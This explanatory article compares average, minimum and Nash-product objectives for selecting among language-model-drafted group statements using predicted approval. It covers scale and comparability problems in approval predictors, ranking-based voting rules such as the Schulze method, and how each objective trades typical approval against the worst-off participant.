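# Average, Minimum or Product: Choosing a Welfare Objective over Predicted Approval of Group Statements

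## Group statements, predicted approval and three ways to combine it

A group statement is a short text setting out a position that several people could endorse, even though they disagree about the subject. Mediators and committee secretaries have long written such texts by hand. A large language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text) can produce dozens of drafts in seconds, so most of the difficulty is now in choosing among them. One way to choose is to have a second model predict how much each member of the group would agree with each draft. Three common ways to combine these predictions into a single score for each draft are to take their average, their minimum or their product.

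### From opinions to a statement

The procedure has four steps: generate, predict, combine and select. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built an early version at the AI company DeepMind, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). In one case, their system worked from three written opinions on whether to lower the speed limit on roads. The first participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes, burns fuel and kills people while barely shortening journeys. The third thought the limits were mainly right and liked the reductions near local schools and parks.

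A language model takes the question and all the opinions and generates candidate statements, each a draft of what the group might jointly say. Bakker and colleagues generated 16. An approval predictor then takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement, and returns the predicted approval, a score for how much that person would agree with the statement. Three people and 16 candidates therefore require 48 predictions. Bakker and colleagues trained their predictor on ratings that earlier participants had given to earlier drafts.

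A welfare objective then combines each candidate's predicted approvals into one number, and the candidate with the highest number goes to the group. Generating N candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one is called best-of-N selection. In the speed-limit case, the objective was the average. The winning statement said current limits were appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement in places such as the streets around schools, along with more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution. It included the second participant's reasons but not their conclusion that limits should be lowered.

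The combining step is ordinary arithmetic done outside both models, so a user can replace the average without retraining either one. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call this step a "transparent lever" over how the process weighs different perspectives. They write about the Habermas Machine, which succeeded the 2022 system and converts the predictions into rankings for a simulated election instead of averaging scores.

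### Why the last step is a value choice

Suppose two people rate two options from 0 to 10. The first option gets a 1 and a 9, and the second gets two 4s. The first has the larger total (10 against 8), but the second has the higher minimum (4 against 1). The ratings don't determine whether two more points in total matter more than three more points in the lowest rating. A more accurate predictor would not settle this, because the conflict remains even when every rating is predicted exactly.

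These ratings come from an experiment in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026), which tested what happens if people leave the decision to a language model. Three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) were given 1,200 cases in which the option with the largest total was different from the option with the largest minimum. Half the cases used random ratings and half used real film ratings. When told which rule to apply, on a subset of 250 cases, the models picked the right option every time. When told to choose a reasonable rule themselves, they always made a recommendation, but their recommendations differed. GPT chose the option with the larger total in 79% of the cases with random ratings and 58% of those with film ratings, compared with 81% and 86% for Qwen and 53% and 40.5% for Claude. In the case above, GPT and Qwen chose the option rated 1 and 9, and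 Claude chose the option rated 4 and 4.

The models were not very consistent with themselves, either. When Du repeated an identical request that left the rule open, the chosen option changed in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. The models also gave a firm recommendation at least 93% of the time when the rule was left open, so a user who doesn't mention the rule will rarely learn that there was one to choose. When users explicitly kept the decision for themselves, the models almost always laid out the alternatives and asked. Du's tasks involved two people and explicit ratings, not written opinions, so the percentages may not apply to drafting statements. But the basic problem still applies, which is that a model can be able to apply a rule without giving its users a stable or agreed reason for applying that one.

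A training procedure can apply a rule for combining people's preferences even if nobody states one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the standard way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns one score per answer from everyone's comparisons. In the idealized case of unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the learned scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does. Under this voting rule, an answer scores well if people tend to prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, which favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. A developer may want that, but the procedure applies the rule even if the developer never considered it.

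Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, raise a similar objection to simply asking a model for a fair statement, because this leaves the definition of fairness to the model and the group cannot see which trade-offs were made. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats equal weighting, consensus and concern for the minimum as different normative priorities. It adds that in high-stakes settings, choosing between them may require participatory or institutional justification as well as good predictions.

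### The three objectives

The group has $n$ members, numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$, and $u_i(s)$ is person $i$'s predicted approval of candidate statement $s$. For now, we assume that every score is positive and that all scores lie on one common scale.

The **utilitarian objective** selects the statement with the highest average predicted approval:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(s)$$

Maximizing the sum picks the same winner as maximizing the average, because $n$ is the same for every candidate. Maximizing the sum descends from the classical utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, which aims at the greatest overall good and counts everyone's happiness equally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism*.

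The **egalitarian objective** selects the statement whose lowest predicted approval is highest:

$$\min_{i} \, u_i(s)$$

The minimum objective is also called Rawlsian or max-min. It is inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the least advantaged fare under them.

The **Nash objective**, or Bernoulli-Nash, selects the statement with the highest product of predicted approvals:

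$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i(s)$$

The product objective comes from Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*, where two people who could both gain from a deal should choose the one that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, used the idea to rank outcomes for a whole society, measuring gains from a state that is among the worst for everyone.

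The ratings from Du's example, divided by ten, can be treated as predicted approvals. Statement A then has 0.1 from the first person and 0.9 from the second, and statement B has 0.4 from each. A scores higher on the utilitarian objective, with an average of 0.5 against 0.4. B scores higher on the egalitarian objective, with a minimum of 0.4 against 0.1. B also scores higher on the Nash objective, with a product of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 against 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

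The product and the minimum can also lead to different choices. If the first person's approval of A rises from 0.1 to 0.2, A's product becomes 0.18, which is higher than B's 0.16. The Nash objective then selects A, as the utilitarian objective does, while the egalitarian objective still selects B.

All of this arithmetic assumes a common scale, which is a strong assumption. Differences between scores must be meaningful, and a score of 0.4 must represent as much approval for one person as for another. Bakker and colleagues adopted the assumption "for simplicity". Tessler and colleagues call it questionable and add that it may reward participants who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. A ranked vote avoids comparing approval between people but ignores how strongly anyone feels.

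### One formula for all three

The average, the product and the minimum look like unrelated operations, but they are points on a single line. Bakker and colleagues wrote the whole line as a family of objectives with one adjustable parameter:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}\quad\text{for every }\alpha\text{ from 0 upwards except 1}$$

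$$W_1=\left(u_1\times u_2\times\dots\times u_n\right)^{1/n}\quad\text{for }\alpha\text{ equal to 1}$$

Here $u_i$ is short for $u_i(s)$, person $i$'s predicted approval of the statement $s$, and $n$ is again the number of people. $W_\alpha$ is the statement's overall score. The parameter $\alpha$ (alpha) is the degree of inequality aversion. The larger it is, the more low approvals pull the score down.

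The first line of the formula is a power mean. It raises each approval to the power $1-\alpha$, averages the results, and then undoes the power to return to the original scale. At $\alpha = 0$ the power is 1, so the formula is a plain average, which is the utilitarian objective. At $\alpha = 1$ the outer exponent would require dividing by zero, so the second line gives the limit of the first as $\alpha$ approaches 1. This limit is the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product. Taking a root doesn't change which of two positive numbers is larger, so the geometric mean and the product select the same statement.

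When $\alpha$ is above 1, the power is negative, so small approvals turn into large terms. With $\alpha = 11$, an approval of 0.1 contributes ten billion to the sum and an approval of 0.9 contributes about 3. Averaging the two terms and then undoing the power gives 0.107, close to the minimum of 0.1. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, $W_\alpha$ approaches the minimum, which is the egalitarian objective.

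For the two statements in the original example the scores run as follows.

| α | Statement A (0.1 and 0.9) | Statement B (0.4 and 0.4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | tie |
| 1 (Nash) | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | B |
| ∞ (egalitarian) | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |

As inequality aversion $\alpha$ increases, statement B keeps the same score because both people approve of it equally. Statement A's score falls steadily, and B overtakes it at exactly $\alpha = 0.5$. If the first person's approval of A were 0.2 instead of 0.1, B would overtake it at about $\alpha = 1.2$. Because $\alpha$ can vary continuously, a user who finds the average too harsh on dissenters can choose a position between it and the minimum.

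There are many other ways to combine scores into one number, but the economist Moulin, in the chapter *Cardinal Welfarism*, derives this family from five requirements. Swapping two people's scores must make no difference, and raising one person's score without changing the others must count as an improvement. Anyone who would approve of two statements equally must have no influence on the choice between them. Multiplying every score by the same positive number must not change the ranking. Shifting approval from a high scorer to a low one must never count as a loss if the total stays the same and the gap between them shrinks. The only continuous objectives that meet all five requirements are those that rank statements the same way as a member of the family with finite $\alpha \ge 0$.

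The last requirement rules out negative values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = -1$, for example, the formula averages squares, so it ranks full approval from one person and none from the other above half approval from each. The plain minimum fits the family slightly awkwardly, because it does not change when scores above the lowest improve. Moulin puts a refinement called leximin at that end of the family. It compares the lowest scores first and, if they tie, moves on to the second lowest.

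### Who the worst-off participant is

The egalitarian objective uses only the score of the worst-off participant, meaning the person with the lowest approval of a given statement. Among the three people who wrote about speed limits, the second would probably be worst off under a draft that endorses the present limits, while the first or third would probably be worst off under a draft calling for lower limits everywhere. So when the objective is used to compare 16 candidates, the scores may come from different people.

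The worst-off participant for a draft need not be disadvantaged in any other way. It can be a wealthy and influential member who dislikes the draft rather than a poor member who likes it. None of the objectives in the family depends on who people are, because exchanging two people's scores must not change the result.

"Rawlsian" is the standard label for the minimum, but Rawls's theory is about social institutions and does not fit a single low score on a single draft very well. *Least-advantaged position* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) stresses that Rawls was concerned with a representative position in the structure of a society, defined by description, and not with whichever actual person is doing worst. *Who are the Least Advantaged* (2006) points out that his least advantaged group includes more people than the strictly worst off.

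DeepMind used this family of objectives in its 2022 study, where changing the objective made no reliable difference to how participants rated the statements. Someone choosing an objective first has to decide what scale to use, because raw predictor scores can be negative and a product of negative numbers is meaningless as a measure of approval. They then have to weigh typical approval against the worst-off participant's approval, consider the arguments for each objective, and decide how much influence one outlier should have. After that, they have to decide whether to score individuals or groups and how to search or train for good statements. Finally, they have to test with real participants whether the choice of objective made any difference.

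## Putting predicted approval on a usable scale

The examples so far used positive scores on a scale that everyone shared, but approval predictors don't produce such scores by default. Developers usually train them on choices between pairs of statements, and a choice shows which statement a person prefers but not how much they like either one.

### What pairwise training leaves undetermined

Bakker and colleagues asked each participant to rate six candidate statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then turned the ratings into pairs. If someone gave one statement a 6 and another a 3, the training data recorded only that they preferred the first. Six ratings yield at most 15 pairs, and fewer once ties and near-ties are removed. The predictor learned to identify the preferred statement in each pair.

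The standard model for data of this kind is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each statement $s$ a raw score $r_i(s)$ for person $i$, and only the difference between two scores affects the predicted choice:

$$P(\text{person } i \text{ prefers } a \text{ to } b)=\sigma\big(r_i(a)-r_i(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r_i(\text{preferred})-r_i(\text{rejected}))$.

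Adding a constant $c$ to all of one person's scores does not change the difference between any two of them, because $(r_i(a)+c)-(r_i(b)+c)=r_i(a)-r_i(b)$. Every predicted choice stays the same and so does the training loss, so the data cannot determine $c$. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) notes that, for reward models in general, adding any function of the prompt to the rewards leaves the Bradley-Terry model unchanged. In an approval predictor the prompt includes the person's opinion, so each person can have a different constant.

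Statisticians usually remove the ambiguity by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all items to sum to zero, and *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) does the same separately for each cluster of users with shared tastes. This makes the scores unique, but we still can't tell from them whether one cluster likes the items more than another does.

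In practice a single network computes everyone's scores, so people who write similar opinions will probably get similar constants. But no training pair compares one person's approval with another's. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a similar case where raters compare poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code, so the learned scores provide no grounded comparison between the two domains. An approval predictor likewise provides no grounded comparison between people.

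### How an offset changes the winner

Suppose a predictor scores two statements, X and Y, for two people, Ann and Ben. The table shows the original scores, and again with 3 added to each of Ben's.

| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, original | 2 | −1 | **1** | −1 | −2 |
| Y, original | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | **0.2** | **0.1** |
| X, Ben + 3 | 2 | 2 | **4** | **2** | **4** |
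| Y, Ben + 3 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The sum picks X both times, because both statements gain the extra 3. The minimum and the product switch from Y to X. Yet training can't distinguish the two versions of the predictor, because both give an 82% probability that Ann prefers X and a 77% probability that Ben prefers Y.

Larger offsets have starker effects. With 100 added to Ben's scores, Ann is worst off under every statement, so the egalitarian objective selects her favourite, and with 100 subtracted it selects Ben's. Ben also has little influence on the product when his offset is high, because a change in his score from 99 to 100.2 raises the product by about 1%, while Ann's change from 0.5 to 2 quadruples it. If a predictor happened to give higher constants to people who write confidently, those people would lose influence under both objectives, and the predictor's accuracy on pairs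 would not reveal this.

The product can also misrank statements when scores are negative, as raw scores often are. Slides from a 2023 talk about the work of Bakker and colleagues show the predictor's output on a scale from −10 to 10. Scores of −2 and −3 have a product of 6, while scores of 1 and 2 have a product of 2, so the Nash objective would rank a statement that both people score below zero above one that both score above zero. If only one score is negative, raising the other lowers the product. For example, −1 and 2 give −2, but −1 and 3 give −3. The appendix by Bakker and colleagues describes their Nash objective as the product of the scores and reports no step that makes them positive.

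Adding the same large constant to every score eliminates negative values, but the larger the constant, the more closely the product's ranking follows the sum's. For example, scores of 1 and 9 have a smaller product than scores of 4 and 4 (9 against 16), but after 10 is added to each score, the uneven pair has the larger product (209 against 196).

### What each objective needs from the scores

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen developed a way to identify which comparisons a rule relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds. A level comparison is a claim that Ann is at least as well off under X as Ben is under Y. A unit comparison is a claim that Ann's gain from switching from Y to X is, for example, twice Ben's loss. A zero comparison is a claim that someone is above or below a fixed neutral point.

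Sen's test is to list the changes to the numbers that make no real difference and check that the rule ranks the options the same way after any of them. The table shows the results for the three objectives, and its last column assumes all scores are positive.

| Change to the scores | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a different constant for each person | same winner | can change | can change |
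| Add one constant for everyone | same winner | same winner | can change |
| Multiply everyone's scores by one positive number | same winner | same winner | same winner |
| Multiply each person's scores by a different positive number | can change | can change | same winner |
| Apply one increasing curve to everyone's scores | can change | same winner | can change |

The average therefore requires comparable units, and the minimum requires comparable levels. The product requires positive values and a meaningful zero for each person, but Ann's and Ben's units don't have to be comparable. Doubling all of Ben's scores doubles every statement's product, so the ranking stays the same.

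In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) survey the theorems behind such results and credit the approach to Sen, to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and to Kevin Roberts. One of Sen's theorems covers the case in which each person's scores can have their own offset and unit. In that case, any continuous rule that counts it as an improvement when everyone gains must follow one fixed person's preferences. A rule that treats people equally therefore needs some kind of comparison between them, or a meaningful zero.

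The product is nearly the only option when each person's scores have a meaningful zero but an unknown unit. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, found that when all scores are positive, the only continuous rules available are products in which each person's score is raised to a power that serves as that person's weight. Treating people equally makes the weights equal, which gives the Nash objective. If scores can also be negative, the only rule available is dictatorship.

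Averaging raw pairwise scores gives extra weight to people whose choices are easy to predict, whether or not they care more. Offsets don't change which statement has the highest average, and the model fixes the unit so that anyone has a 73% chance of choosing a statement that scores 1 point higher for them. But this unit measures how predictable a choice is. Ben might reliably choose one of two drafts while finding them almost equally good, and his scores for them would still differ widely. Training on pairs also treats a 7 against a 4 exactly like a 7 against a 1.

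The objectives between the average and the minimum, which have a finite inequality aversion α, all need a meaningful zero because their choices can change when everyone's scores shift by the same amount. Deschamps and Gevers proved a theorem, restated by Blackorby and Bossert, about scales on which levels and units are comparable but the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. On such scales, only the sum (with some freedom in breaking ties) and leximin, the refinement of the minimum, meet a few standard fairness and consistency requirements. Roberts (2006) later criticized the approach on similar grounds in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, arguing that even with comparable levels and differences, the feasible rules must ignore a range of distributional concerns.

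There is a way to keep an adjustable middle ground without a zero. The Kolm-Pollak rules, also in Blackorby and Bossert's survey, select the statement with the lowest value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma u_i(s)}$$

where $u_i(s)$ is person $i$'s score for statement $s$. The parameter γ (gamma) works like α. Near 0 the rule behaves like the sum, and at very large values it behaves like the minimum. On Ann and Ben's original scores it picks X at γ = 0.1 and Y at γ = 1. It accepts negative scores and ignores a constant added for everyone. It does not ignore a constant added for Ben alone, which changes Ben's weight, and the meaning of any particular γ depends on the unit.

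### Averaging logarithms is multiplying

The choice between the utilitarian and Nash objectives also depends on the form in which the predictor reports approval. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\log(p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n)=\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_n$$

Averaging log-probabilities therefore applies the Nash objective to the probabilities. Users can easily do this by accident, because language models usually output the likelihood of text as a logarithm.

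Even when approvals are calibrated probabilities of agreement, the statement with the highest average can depend on the scale used. This happens with the earlier statements A, with approvals of 0.1 and 0.9, and B, with approvals of 0.4 and 0.4.

| Scale | Average for A | Average for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, $p$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Log-probability, $\log p$ | −1.20 | −0.92 | B |
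| Log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.00 | −0.41 | A |

On the log scale, a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 is as large as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, so small changes in low approvals have a large effect. On the log-odds scale, strong approval from one person can cancel equally strong disapproval from another. B has the highest minimum on all three scales, because each conversion preserves the order of the scores.

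Exponentiating the raw scores is a valid way to make them all positive. It turns Ben's unknown offset into an unknown multiplier, which doesn't change which statement has the highest product. But by the same identity, $e^{r_1}\times e^{r_2}=e^{r_1+r_2}$, so the Nash objective on exponentiated scores always picks the same statement as the utilitarian objective on raw scores.

To describe how much weight goes to people with low approval, one must therefore specify the scale as well as α. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, place the choice of scale in a preparatory stage, before any formal rule applies, and warn that other people may not agree with the scales an observer selects.

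### Ways to fix the scale

The simplest idea is to pass each raw score through a sigmoid, which puts every value between 0 and 1 but doesn't fix the offset. With no further information, $\sigma(r_i(s))$ is the probability that the person prefers $s$ to an imaginary statement with a score of 0, which is a different and arbitrary standard for each person. The sigmoid even makes the utilitarian objective worse, because adding a constant to one person's scores can now change the winner, which it couldn't do when the objective averaged raw scores. With sigmoids, the original scores give totals of 1.15 for X and 1.17 for Y, so Y wins. If we add 3 to Ben's scores, the totals become 1.76 and 1.58, so X wins.

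**A reference statement** removes the offset. The designer subtracts each person's score for one fixed text, such as "We have not reached a shared position", from that person's score for every candidate, so any constant in Ben's scores cancels. If the reference scores −1 for Ann and −2 for Ben, then X brings them gains of 3 and 1, and Y brings gains of 1.5 and 2.2. These gains stay the same when Ben's raw scores all rise by 3. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* centres a single model's reward on a reference response in the same way, then applies a sigmoid and a logarithm. Applying all three steps to each person's scores and summing the results would give a Nash objective over the probabilities that each person prefers the statement to the reference.

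The method suits the product best because it supplies the zero that the product needs, much as the outcome without a deal does in Nash's theory of bargaining. Using it with the minimum requires assuming that the reference is equally good or bad for everyone, which is often false. If the reference is the status quo, a person who likes the status quo will seem to gain little from any draft and will usually count as the worst off. With the product, a problem arises when someone prefers the reference to a draft, because the gain is then negative and the designer has to exclude the draft or set the gain to zero. The predictor's score for the reference must also be reasonable, which is doubtful if the training data contained nothing like it.

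**Calibration to absolute ratings** uses information that pairwise training discards. The designer collects new ratings, counts a 5 or higher as agreement, and fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities of agreement. Predicted approval can be called a probability only if the converted scores match how often people agree. For example, about 70% of people should agree in cases where the converted score is 0.7.

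Fitting a single curve for everyone can still leave individual offsets in place. Suppose a raw score of 1 corresponds to 80% agreement among people who write like Ann and 40% among people who write like Ben. If the two types are equally common, the fitted curve returns 60% for both, which is calibrated overall but too low for people like Ann and too high for people like Ben. Checking calibration separately for different kinds of participants would expose the error. Tessler and colleagues raise a related concern that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who normally communicate in non-standard English or another language.

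Designers can also estimate each person's offset from a few of that person's ratings. Bakker and colleagues already collected a suitable rating from participants before they wrote an opinion. Each participant rated a position statement, which rephrased the question as an assertion, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." Comparing that rating with the predictor's score for the same statement would give a personal correction, but a rough one, because single ratings are noisy. Collecting more ratings would take more of the participants' time.

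Even a perfectly calibrated probability of agreement does not measure how strongly a person agrees. A person who is 90% likely to "somewhat agree" gets the same score as one who is 90% likely to "strongly agree".

**Predicting the 1–7 rating directly** skips the pairwise comparisons and keeps some information about how strongly people approve. The ratings have labels, so a 6 has a meaning without reference to another statement, and all values are positive. But people use scales differently, and one person's 5 may express as much approval as another's 6. The steps between ratings may also be unequal. Averaging predicted ratings assumes equal steps, whereas Bakker and colleagues chose a model for their own statistical analysis that keeps the order of the seven points without that assumption.

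The product also depends on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. Suppose two people rate two statements on a scale from 1 to 7. A statement rated 1 and 7 has a product of 7, so it beats a statement rated 2 and 3, which has a product of 6. If the designer numbers the same seven answers from 0 to 6, the products become 0 and 2, and the second statement wins. Under that numbering, one "strongly disagree" makes a statement's product zero, so it loses to any statement with a product above zero.

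A predictor can also return a probability for each of the seven answers, and the designer can then explicitly set how much each answer is worth. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the pairwise model is a special case of a broader probabilistic reward framework, so this richer output doesn't require a completely different theory.

Another option is to ask a general-purpose language model for the rating, with no special training. An early test of a similar approach used rankings instead of ratings. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted people's rankings of statements significantly less well than a much smaller reward model trained for the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so the comparison is worth repeating with a current model.

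**Rescaling each person to 0–1** gives everyone's least-liked candidate a 0 and most-liked candidate a 1. This removes both the offset and the unit, and needs no new data. But it makes the strong assumption that the distance from worst to best is equally important for everyone. Someone who finds all 16 drafts nearly equivalent gets the same range as someone who loves one and detests another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tying the scale to people's most and least preferred outcomes may make comparisons possible, but has trouble with expensive tastes and with preferences people have adapted to their circumstances.

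Rescaling also makes the result depend on drafts that have no chance of winning. With only X and Y available, Ann's scores become 1 and 0, Ben's become 0 and 1, and the drafts tie on all three objectives. If a third draft is added with raw scores of 0 from Ann and −5 from Ben, it stretches Ben's scale, so X rises to 0.77 for Ben and wins on all three objectives. If the third draft instead gets −5 from Ann and 0 from Ben, Y rises to 0.79 for Ann and wins on all three. Neither third draft comes close to winning, and nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. When a language model generates the candidates at random, the choice therefore depends partly on luck.

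### The case for rankings

All of these repairs are meant to establish the comparison between people that Tessler and colleagues call questionable. Their worry about exaggeration still applies when a system predicts approval from written opinions, because participants can write a more extreme opinion than they hold even if they never report a number.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), the Habermas Machine avoids comparing scores between people by using each person's scores only to rank the candidate statements. Ben's ranking stays the same if his scores all rise by 3, double, or pass through a sigmoid. The unknown offset therefore has no effect, and pairwise training is enough to produce the ranking.

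The system then uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings. This method compares candidates two at a time by counting how many people rank each above the other. A candidate that beats all the others head to head wins. If the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the method compares chains of victories by the weakest win in each. *habermas machine* uses this method because it resists strategic voting and prevents near-copies of a candidate from splitting the vote. The second property is useful when a language model may write several versions of the same draft.

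Ignoring how strongly people feel can change the winner. Suppose two people each give A an approval of 0.60 and B 0.55, while a third gives A 0.05 and B 0.55. A majority ranks A first, so A wins under the Schulze method, but the average, minimum and product all pick B. If the scores are meaningful, the ranking omits one person's strong objection to A. It also counts two differences of 0.05, which may be smaller than the predictor's error, as two full votes.

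Rankings do not eliminate strategy either. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that, with three or more possible winners, any rule that accepts all rankings and always picks a single winner is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Rankings do limit the effect of exaggeration, because a participant can change the order of the candidates but cannot claim to care a thousand times more than everyone else.

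Rankings still depend on accurate predictions. Tessler and colleagues recommend letting participants see and correct their predicted preferences, and accounting for the uncertainty in the predictions for each person. They also report that the simulated election, meaning the predictor together with the voting rule, contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. This supports selecting carefully among drafts, but it does not show that rankings select better than averages.

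### Aiming at welfare with rankings alone

Someone who accepts rankings can still pursue one of the three objectives indirectly. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) studied positional scoring rules, which give each candidate a fixed number of points for each place in a person's ranking and elect the candidate with the most points. They asked which point values maximize expected welfare when welfare is measured by the average, the product, the minimum or an objective in between.

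Their answer uses the utility a voter typically gets from the candidate they rank in each place. For the utilitarian objective, $k$-th place gets the expected utility of a voter's $k$-th choice. For the Nash objective, it gets the expected logarithm of that utility. For the egalitarian objective, the best rule in large groups is veto, which gives one point for every place except last. With four candidates and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give the following points, rescaled so that first place gets 1 and last place gets 0.

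| Objective | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Nash | 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The utilitarian row is the Borda count. The gap between third and last place grows down the table, so avoiding people's least-liked candidates becomes more important than choosing their favourites.

These are averages over many possible elections, so they don't guarantee a good result in any particular one. The utilitarian rule is optimal for any number of voters, and Armstrong and Mattei give an exact Nash version whose points depend on the size of the group. The Nash points in the table and the egalitarian result are limits for large numbers of voters, so they fit a group of five poorly. The theory also assumes that voters' utilities are independent of one another. In simulations that placed voters and candidates in a common space,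 so that people close together liked similar options, the best points often differed sharply from those given by the formula. Political opinions probably resemble that case more than the independent one.

The formulas also depend on comparisons between people. They assume that everyone's utilities come from the same distribution, so one person's second choice is worth as much, on average, as anyone else's. A group that adopts such a rule no longer needs the predictor's scores to be comparable, but it does need to believe that its members have as much at stake as one another.

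## How each objective trades typical approval against the worst-off participant

Even if every score is a calibrated probability of agreement, so that 0.8 means the same for everyone, the three objectives can pick three different statements. The table shows five people's predicted approvals of three candidate statements, with the winner on each objective in bold.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average | Product | Minimum |
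|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | **0.78** | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.73 | **0.162** | 0.35 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.028 | **0.45** |

The table doesn't account for error in the predictions, and raising the single 0.10 to 0.20 would make A win on the product too.

### What each choice costs

The fifth person is worst off under all three statements, so the trade-offs are easy to compare. Moving from B to A raises the other four people's approval by 0.50 in total and lowers the fifth person's by 0.25, which leaves that person with only a one in ten chance of agreeing with a statement issued in the group's name.

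Moving from B to C raises the fifth person's approval by 0.10 and lowers the other four's by a total of 1.30. Nobody is more likely than not to agree with C. It wins under the minimum objective only because the person who likes it least dislikes B slightly more.

The winning statement depends on how much weight the fifth person's approval gets. If it counts less than twice as much as anyone else's, A wins, because the others gain 0.50 in total from A over B, twice the 0.25 that the fifth person loses. B wins if it counts between 2 and 13 times as much, and C wins if it counts more than 13 times as much.

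A designer could build in such a weight directly by maximizing a mix of total and minimum approval. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) points out that it is unclear how large the weight should be. The mix also gives the worst-off participant the same extra weight whether their approval is 0.10 or 0.90, as long as it is the lowest. In the family of objectives with inequality aversion α, the weights instead depend on how far apart participants are in approval.

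### The exchange rate between two people

To find those weights, we can ask how much the overall score $W_\alpha$ rises when one person's approval $u_i$ rises slightly. Differentiating the formula for $W_\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{\partial W_\alpha}{\partial u_i}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{W_\alpha}{u_i}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Everything on the right except $u_i$ is the same for all members of the group, so the weight on a small gain for person $i$ is proportional to $u_i^{-\alpha}$. Chen and Hooker express this as an exchange rate. If person $i$ has the lower approval and gains one small unit, the overall score stays the same when person $j$ loses $(u_j/u_i)^\alpha$ units. The table shows how many times more a small gain counts for the person with the lower approval.

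| α | 0.2 compared with 0.8 | 0.10 compared with 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 1 (Nash) | 4 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 90 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 77,000 |

Under the egalitarian objective the rate is infinite, because no gain for the person at 0.8 can make up for any loss to the person at 0.2. At every α, the rate depends only on the ratio between the two approvals, so 0.1 and 0.4 give the same rate as 0.2 and 0.8.

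The rates apply to small changes and shrink as the two approvals move closer together. For larger changes, doubling one person's approval offsets halving another's under the product objective. Moving from A to B multiplies the fifth person's approval by 3.5 and the product of the other four approvals by 0.57, so the overall product grows by a factor of 1.99.

Chen and Hooker object that α has no apparent meaning outside the formula, so it is hard to say which value suits a given application. It can help to choose an acceptable exchange rate first and calculate α from it. Suppose the members of a group would accept a loss of at most 0.02 for someone at 0.8 in return for a gain of 0.01 for someone at 0.2. The rate is then 2, and α is $\log 2/\log 4=0.5$. With that α, they should also accept a rate of about 3.1 between 0.95 and 0.10. They may well not, and then no single α describes their view.

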